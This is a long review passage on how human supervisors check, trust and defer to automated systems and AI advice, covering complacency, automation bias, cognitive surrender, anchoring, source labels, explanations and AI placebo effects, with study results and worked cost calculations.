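Merritt and colleagues argue that people can be complacent without trusting a machine very much, because other work may pull their attention away. They wrote a questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring automation while busy and gave it to 475 people online, who also said how often they would check the automation in some imaginary situations. People who valued monitoring more said they would check more (complacency and intended checking had a correlation of −0.42). Scores on an older scale, which mostly asks whether people trust machines such as cash dispensers, had no such relationship to their answers. The study relied on what people said they would do, and busy people may well check less than they intend.

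### Too much work and too little

Even if competing work causes complacency, giving supervisors less of it may not help, because their minds may wander when they have nothing else to do.

Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish active fatigue, which comes from sustained mental effort, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to respond to. Their main example of passive fatigue is a driver monitoring a car that steers itself. In one simulator study they describe, the drivers' pupils gradually shrank, a sign of falling arousal. By the end, the drivers reported more mind wandering and tended to react more slowly to sounds.

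Pilots' minds also wander more when automation leaves them with less to do. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots flew simulated approaches and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. The automation had given them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to use that time to think about unrelated things.

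Gouraud and colleagues suspected that mind wandering is connected to complacency, because people who come to rely on a system may shift their attention from it to their own thoughts. If so, a more reliable system should produce more mind wandering. They tested this prediction in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen people watched an autopilot steer an unmanned aircraft around obstacles on a radar screen for about 50 minutes on each of two days. The autopilot steered into another obstacle 40% of the time on one day and 7% of the time on the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

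People trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but there was no detectable difference in how often they thought about something unrelated (p = 0.52). Unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. Participants also had to click a button to acknowledge every manoeuvre on both days, which may have kept them about equally busy. An autopilot that makes 5 errors in 67 attempts is still unreliable, so the result is weak evidence about systems that run for weeks without a failure. But if the result holds up, it suggests that complacency and mind wandering are partly separate problems. People seem to move their attention to other work when they judge that the machine needs less monitoring, whereas their thoughts drift over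 time, however reliable the machine is.

Low workload is not always harmful, either. People in the 1993 experiment who only had to watch the gauges did very well, but they had a fault to catch at least every five minutes, far more often than a reliable system would produce one.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, concluded that shifting effort, overload and boredom each partly explain why performance declines during multitasking. They had 123 people respond to some targets and ignore others while tracking an object in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. If people were shifting effort to whichever task seemed more worthwhile, one task should have improved as the other declined. If they were overloaded, performance should have fallen most when the targets came quickly, and if they were bored, when the targets came slowly.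 Performance did decline, but the timing depended on what the researchers measured and on the speed of the targets. Because people performed both tasks by hand, the study doesn't show which one they would have neglected if a machine had been doing it.

### When is it right to check less?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had not shown complacency to be a fault in the supervisor. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. It also makes sense to check a system less often if it seldom fails. In their view, supervisors are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, and we cannot tell this from a missed failure. Merritt and colleagues similarly call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from the errors it is supposed to cause.

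The optimal rate depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Suppose an agent's actions sometimes fail, each failure causes a loss of $5,000, and a check costs $2 of the supervisor's time and catches 80% of failures. A check pays when

p × 0.8 × $5,000 > $2

where p is the probability that the action will fail. If one action in 1,000 fails, a check has an expected gain of $4, twice its cost. If one in 4,000 fails, the expected gain is $1 and the supervisor is wasting money by checking. The break-even point is one failure in 2,000 actions. A supervisor who stops checking the second agent will let through some failures that they could have caught, and they are still right to stop.

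By the same reasoning, a high approval rate for an agent's approval prompts doesn't by itself show that users are complacent. We would also need to know how often the actions were harmful, how bad the harm was, and how much time and effort a proper check would have taken.

A heavier workload can raise the cost of a check. If checking interrupts other work and so costs $5 instead of $2, the break-even point rises to one failure in 800 actions. The busy supervisor should then stop checking even the agent that fails once in 1,000 actions. This is a good decision given the workload, though whoever set the workload may have chosen badly.

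Researchers have tried to answer Moray and Inagaki by recording where people look. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked at its part of the screen less than operators who caught them, and two other studies had similar results. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the misses, but it doesn't show that these operators checked less than they should have. Eye tracking is also an imperfect measure of checking, because people can apparently look at a gauge without attending to it. When two teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, the complacency persisted.

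In some ways the 1992 experiment offers a better reply. The group with changing reliability caught far more failures than the constant-reliability group and, as far as the researchers could tell, did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. If so, the constant-reliability group gained nothing by neglecting the gauges, which is hard to call optimal. The reply isn't decisive, because a small experiment can miss a small difference in performance, and the researchers had told everyone to focus on the manual tasks. They had also told everyone to catch the computer's failures, but not how much a missed failure mattered compared with a badly filled tank, so nobody can calculate the optimal rate of checking.

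### Judging a system by a short run of successes

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows the failure rate. In practice they usually have to guess it from experience, and with rare failures a short run of experience is a poor guide. The table shows how likely a supervisor is to see no failures at all from each of the two agents in the example, assuming that they would notice any failure that occurred:

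| Actions so far | Agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 (worth checking) | Agent that fails 1 time in 4,000 (not worth checking) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 500 | 61% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 47% |

A run of 500 actions without a failure is weak evidence about whether a supervisor has the safer or the riskier agent, because it is only about one and a half times as likely with the safer one. Most supervisors would probably still feel that they knew the agent well after such a run. To rule out a failure rate above the break-even point with 95% confidence, they would need about 6,000 failure-free actions.

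Supervisors are more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. If 100 people each supervise the riskier agent for 500 actions, about 61 will see no failures and will stop checking if they go by their own experience. The other 39 will see at least one failure and may overestimate the risk, so the group's average experience is accurate even though most of its members have seen too few failures. Each person who stops checking saves $20,000 over the next 10,000 actions but can expect to lose $40,000 from failures that checks would have caught.

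The assumption that supervisors notice every failure is optimistic, because an agent can leave a silent defect, an error that no alarm or failed test reveals. A supervisor who doesn't check that action will count it as a success. Suppose the supervisors of the riskier agent check one action in ten, catch 80% of the failures among those, and hear of no others. After 500 actions, 96 of the 100 supervisors will have seen no failures. Checking less makes the agent look safer, which gives supervisors a reason to check even less.

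Even a supervisor who knows the failure rate can go wrong by applying it to a task where failures cost more. If the agent fails once in 4,000 times and a failure costs $5,000, checking isn't worth the money. If the same agent moves from a test system to a live database, where a failure costs $50,000, each check has an expected gain of $10. The supervisor should then start checking again, even though the agent is just as reliable as before.

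## Why do supervisors accept a machine's wrong advice?

Less checking easily explains why people make omission errors, but commission errors are harder to explain because the evidence against the machine's advice may be on the same screen. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both.

### Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment

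*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

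The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

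The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to 84. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, the scores were 83 and 72. The aided students were not detectably better at following the target, so there is no sign that they neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick.

They underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

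Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

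### Not looking, discounting and deferring

People may follow wrong advice because they never look for other evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. Either may result from deferring to the computer as a presumed authority, which could lead one person not to check the gauges and another to decide that the gauges must be broken. A researcher who records only which button someone pressed can't tell these cases apart.

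To test whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer, rather than fail to look at it, Skitka made sure that they had seen it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with two engines. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. When the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, the students on average favoured neither, whereas a tendency to discount the gauges would have led them to side with the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it.

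Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked them. This seems plausible, but the students differed more than their average suggests, with some leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges. They also chose calmly on paper, knowing how reliable each source was, so their choices don't reflect whatever might make a busy person discount a gauge.

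Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tracked how people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and the aid named the fault when something broke. To verify a diagnosis, students had to click on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer logged which readings each student viewed.

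In the second of two experiments, 88 students eventually received a wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked what they had seen:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but couldn't correctly report what they showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was actually much lower.
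- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

The four students in the middle group had apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar gaps in their memory. The first experiment supports this interpretation. Of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading but spent no longer on each than usual, whereas students who noticed the error slowed down. Mosier, Skitka and Heers likewise found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

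Active discounting therefore seems rare, although 11 errors are too few to estimate how rare. Most of the students who made errors had paid too little attention, and some of them would have looked diligent in the log.

Romeo and Conti (2025) also emphasize checking in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without improving their decisions, while people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong recommendations. The experience of the students who looked at the evidence without taking it in suggests that this effort has to include thinking about the evidence as well as opening it.

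There is less evidence for deference. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues thought that people may treat a computer as an authority, or share responsibility with it as they would with a teammate and so make less effort. In the 1999 experiment, students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But the students answered after the flights, so those who had followed the aid closely may have concluded from their own behaviour that it had been in charge.

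### When is agreement a bias?

A supervisor who agrees with a machine may simply be right. Even if both are wrong, the supervisor may have made the same mistake without help. Suppose a scan is so ambiguous that half of all doctors misread it on their own, and half misread it in the same way after a machine has done so. The machine has then made no difference. The test for automation bias is whether people make an error more often with wrong advice than they would have made it alone:

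bias = (share who make the error after wrong advice) − (share who make the same error unaided)

The omission errors in the 1999 experiment easily pass this test, since students with the aid made them 41% of the time and students without it 3% of the time. The experiment had no such comparison for commission errors, because the students without an aid had no automated instructions to follow. But with accurate gauges in front of them, they would have been very unlikely to press the wrong button 65% of the time, as the students with the aid did.

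In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, over 40% of the students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis of a fault, while 92.9% of those without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. In a study of flight crews mentioned by Aviation Today, 75% of those with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

Passing the test does not mean that people would be better off without the machine. The aid in the 1999 experiment caused errors that hardly anyone made without it, but its users still had the higher total score. They would have done better still if they had also checked its instructions against the gauges, which took little effort here. If checking took a lot of effort, accepting a few wrong instructions might be the best policy, for the same reason that it can be right to stop checking a reliable agent.

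### Doctors given wrong advice

Many clinical experiments compare how people perform with wrong advice and with correct advice. The difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from correct advice, so it is usually larger than the bias, which is the harm alone.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

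*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings. Some of the findings marked an aneurysm where there was none. The table gives the results of both experiments by level of experience. For the brain scans, it shows how often readers rated a scan with a false AI finding as unremarkable.

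| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: correct advice | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable: no advice | Scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Less experienced readers were more easily misled in both experiments. This may be partly sensible, because a reader who can barely tell a harmless bulge in an artery from an aneurysm has good reason to rely heavily on a second opinion, whereas an expert has better evidence of their own.

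The experiments disagree about whether wrong advice misleads experts. Very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong, but the false aneurysms did not affect very experienced readers of brain scans. This could be because the mammogram figures are not compared with unaided readings, or because the brain-scan figures rest on only 30 ratings in each group and could miss a moderate effect. Neither experiment shows how often doctors would follow wrong advice in practice. Users might soon lose confidence in a product that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases, but they might check less when using a much more accurate one.

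In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

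Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each person was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The difference was presumably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since both groups received good advice on the other three.

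The trial shows that the errors mattered even though the physicians had trained with AI and were free to ignore it. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) included an unaided group in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, and their results show how much this matters. They asked people questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

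In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 121 people answered seven questions with tempting wrong answers alone. Another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning.

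Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot, so the 79.8% is not a measure of bias. People working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong, while people with access to the chatbot got 68.5% wrong when it was faulty, only 14.3 percentage points more.

The 14.3-point increase in the error rate understates the effect of consulting the chatbot, because people consulted it on only 52.8% of the faulty questions. If the chatbot had no effect when they didn't consult it, consulting it raised their error rate by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. This is a substantial bias, but it is about a third of what the adoption rate suggests.

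The label "surrender" also assumes that people got their answers from the chatbot. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of the responses to faulty advice as surrender because the person gave the same answer as the chatbot. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would also count.

The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in a control group. Shaw and Nave see this as a reduction in surrender.

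By the test for bias, the result is less encouraging. Everyone also answered one randomly chosen question without the chatbot, and the group with money and feedback did much better on that as well:

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Cost of faulty advice, in percentage points | 11.7 | 18.7 |

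Faulty advice did, if anything, more harm with money and feedback, although the difference between 11.7 and 18.7 could easily be chance. People seem to have rejected more wrong answers largely because they had become better at the questions, which is an improvement but not evidence that they had become less susceptible to the machine.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both this and automation bias. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often used it less afterwards, and a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, in which people often preferred an algorithm's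 judgement to a person's on structured tasks. In Shaw and Nave's own first experiment, participants rejected only 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers.

Supervisors may be more averse to a machine's advice when lives are at stake. In *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions using a replica of a real AI system for selecting targets. The researchers had looked for automation bias but found strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

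Some reluctance to strike would be right in such cases, whether a person or a machine recommended it, because a false alarm can kill civilians. Researchers can separate this caution from a dislike of algorithms by comparing how supervisors respond to the same advice from each.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) set out a theory of how people's reliance on AI depends on what they know about it. They tested it by asking people in nine countries to make hypothetical military decisions with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. In results published in 2024, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight ability overrate themselves.

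If the same pattern holds as individuals learn, a short introduction to AI could make a wary supervisor too trusting. The study does not establish this, because it compared different people, and those who know a lot about AI probably differ in other ways too. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that a later study of American cadets suggests training could reduce automation bias, though he added that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military. However, flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study even after 20 hours of training.

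### Excessive trust or a mental shortcut?

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 philosophy article, examines what supervisors do wrong when they follow a machine's bad advice. It distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. The article likens this to complacency and considers it a plausible case of negligence. In the strong form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, which the article attributes to an excessive and unwarranted transfer of trust.

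Supervisors may instead follow the machine mainly as a mental shortcut. Skitka and her colleagues took roughly this view when they wrote that most people choose the path of least cognitive effort. A supervisor can accept the machine's advice without trusting it much, simply because judging the situation independently is more work.

The 1999 experiment supports the shortcut explanation. The students underestimated the aid's reliability and knew that the gauges were perfect, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Manzey and colleagues also found that trust can change without a matching change in checking. Some of their students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. Their trust fell sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses. They nevertheless kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen it fail.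 If trust controlled checking, they should have checked less as their trust returned.

Trust still plays some part. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Perhaps the effort of checking determines how tempting it is to accept advice unchecked, while trust helps people decide whether doing so is safe enough.

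The distinction matters for deciding what to change. A supervisor who is saving effort may check more if checking becomes quicker, but one who has seen the contrary evidence and still sides with the machine needs a reason to think differently about it. Manzey and colleagues' four students who opened every reading they needed but didn't take in the evidence are hard to place in either group. Calling them negligent seems harsh because they did check, and they can't have trusted the aid over evidence they hadn't taken in.

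## How do labels, explanations and the order of presentation change a supervisor's judgement?

Two supervisors can receive the same advice from a machine and respond differently because one saw it earlier, under another label or with an explanation. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the machine's output the same and changing how they present it. The results matter because a designer can usually change a display more easily than the system's accuracy.

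### Advice before or after the supervisor's own judgement

People who see a suggestion before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessments together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessments.

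The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the group that saw the AI's output first and 89% in the other group. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the group that saw its output first agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

An AI reading X-rays marked a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. The X-ray evidence is almost the same at 59% and 60%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% shows the triangle's influence. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's assessment first and 11 points for those who made their own decision first.

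Seeing the AI's output first seemed to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the AI-first group's accuracy was 96% when the AI was right, against 94% for the other group, and 62% against 66% when it was wrong. These differences are too small for a study of 19 people to establish, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

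Deciding first also has a drawback. The eight radiologists who did so made 10,560 diagnoses and changed only 70 after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with it. They may have considered the AI's assessments and rejected them, or become anchored to their own answers. Fogliato and colleagues also cite mixed results from experiments with non-experts. In one, people who decided first relied less on wrong advice, but another found that the order had no effect.

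For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much weight pathology experts gave an AI's estimates. The weight is the fraction of the distance an expert moves from their own estimate toward the AI's, so moving from 40% to 50% when the AI's estimate is 60% is a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.51. This could be reasonable, since averaging the two estimates is the best policy if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors. The experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure, which could also be reasonable if hurrying made their own estimates worse.

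Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had seventy clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The clinicians scored 85% overall when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI alone outscored clinicians using conventional resources, so anchoring on its opinion would often have helped.

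The order also changed what the AI wrote. When clinicians went first, the AI could read their answers before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. A supervisor who tells an AI what they think before asking for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that repeats their own.

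*First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary had more influence on people's attitudes to a product and their intention to buy it when they read it before user reviews rather than after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. A supervisor who reads an agent's summary before its log is in a similar situation, although choosing a product is rather different from looking for mistakes.

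### Attribution to a person or a machine

A source label can affect how much someone trusts a piece of work and how carefully they examine it, but one can change without the other. For example, a reviewer may distrust code marked as AI-generated without inspecting it more carefully.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments attributed to a human, an AI or some combination of the two. They rated comments labelled "human" higher for trust and overall quality than those labelled "AI". The estimated difference was about 0.76 on both measures, more than six times its standard error. Comments attributed to a human with AI assistance also earned more trust than those attributed to an AI, but comments attributed to an AI with human assistance did not. This last comparison is less certain because only 67% of participants correctly identified who was supposed to have written those comments.

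Labels seem to matter less when readers can see differences in the work itself. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared advice with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. Participants rated expert advice more favourably than AI advice on eight of ten dimensions, by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations, and changing the label on expert advice made little difference. However, wrong labels reduced the experts' advantage in ratings of how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

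*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to record how developers reviewed four sets of code changes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as the work of a language model. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. The label made developers spend longer on the code but did not make them review it more thoroughly. Extra time on a passage is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor has checked it better.

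### Stated accuracy and confidence

A supervisor who knows how accurate a system is can decide how much to rely on it. Most of the students in Skitka's paper experiment did this sensibly, following whichever source they had been told was more reliable. If the system is well calibrated, a supervisor can also use a confidence figure for each answer to identify which answers to doubt, which isn't possible from overall accuracy alone.

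Suppose a supervisor working alone is right 70% of the time, an AI is 65% confident in its answer, and their errors are independent. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer has about an 81% chance of being right. If they disagree, the supervisor's answer still has a 56% chance of being right, so the supervisor should keep it but be less sure of it. The supervisor should switch to the AI's answer only when the AI's confidence exceeds their own.

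Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether people use confidence figures in this way. Their team at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different presentation of the fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on about 60% of them, so its low confidence was justified.

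When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than people working unaided (p = 0.042), so an honest, low confidence figure was not enough to prevent people from following wrong verdicts. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided people. This doesn't show that adding the confidence figure made people more trusting, because one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two groups differed.

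### When explanations help

Explanations often make supervisors more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, when they should help supervisors tell the two apart. This happens because the AI's reasoning supports whatever answer it has given. If the AI has misread a source, for example, its explanation may follow logically from the misreading, and a supervisor who checks only whether the explanation makes sense can miss the error.

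In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not reliably improve overall.

People who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better. They judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for the unaided group. The difference when it was wrong could be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still have been useful when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

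In signal detection terms, agreeing with a right verdict is a hit and agreeing with a wrong one is a false alarm, whether or not the person saw the verdict. The unaided group's hit rate was 71.3% and its false-alarm rate about 38.5%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.85. With quotations, the rates were 79.3% and 36.0%, and d′ was about 1.18, so the quotations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. An explanation that only made people readier to agree would leave d′ at 0.85. If it raised the hit rate to 86%, it would also raise the false-alarm rate to about 59%, and overall accuracy would increase by only about one percentage point.

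*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. For example, suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not prime. If it explains that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check this in a minute, whereas finding the factors would take much longer. But if it only says that numbers like this are rarely prime, the person still has to do the original task.

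An agent might delete a function from a program and say that nothing else uses it. If it only writes a paragraph about why the function was obsolete, the supervisor has to search the code to check. A link that runs the search makes checking quick, provided that the search covers everywhere the function might appear.

The supervisor's skill also affects whether checking is easier. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after workers in the same pool had gained more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer detectably helped, and showing the full output and its confidence now reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences.

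Another approach is to avoid presenting a single answer. Jain and colleagues showed one group two explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. This group did not over-rely on the fact-checker, but it did no better than the unaided group when the fact-checker was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The study interprets this asymmetry as over-reliance. But there is no evidence that seeing two answers made people less accurate than working unaided, even on questions the AI got wrong.

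### Help from an AI that doesn't exist

Presentation can affect people even when a system gives them no advice. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people solved word puzzles after hearing that a system would adapt the difficulty to suit them. The system supposedly responded to their errors in one version, and in the other an AI used a webcam to monitor their heart rate and facial expressions. Neither version actually adapted the difficulty.

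The first experiment compared separate groups, with 255 people in the analysis. In the second, 75 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used a different task, in which 64 people identified briefly flashed letters. Half of them read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and half that it had made their performance worse. The table compares supposed help from the system with no help:

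| Experiment | Expected performance | Rated performance afterwards | Measured performance, with and without "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, error-based system | Higher | Higher | 71.1% and 70.6% correct |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam system, first experiment | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 67.6% and 70.6% correct |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam system, second experiment | Higher | Higher | 61.2% and 60.8% correct |
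| Kloft and colleagues | Higher | Higher | 90.1% and 89.4% correct |

Kosch and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in measured performance in their experiments. In the second experiment, people who expected more help from the AI did improve slightly more with it (a correlation of 0.28), but this doesn't show that the expectation caused the improvement.

Kloft and colleagues found a small difference in performance, and people were also about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on. But people greatly overestimated the benefit. The average of their predictions beforehand and their estimates afterwards was about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The measured difference was equivalent to between one and two letters.

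Belief in the AI may not have caused even this small improvement. Ten of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had not believed in it, and another 27 had some doubts. The effect did not vary with belief, but with only ten disbelievers the study could easily have missed a difference.

The negative description did not remove people's optimism. In a follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who were questioned no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Careless reading therefore explains only some of the optimism.

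People who supervise an agent with help from a second AI may likewise feel they are catching more errors when they are not. This is only a plausible extension, because nobody in these experiments was monitoring a machine. Still, a company shouldn't take supervisors' praise for a monitoring tool as evidence that the tool works.

### "Confirm" or "find the error"?

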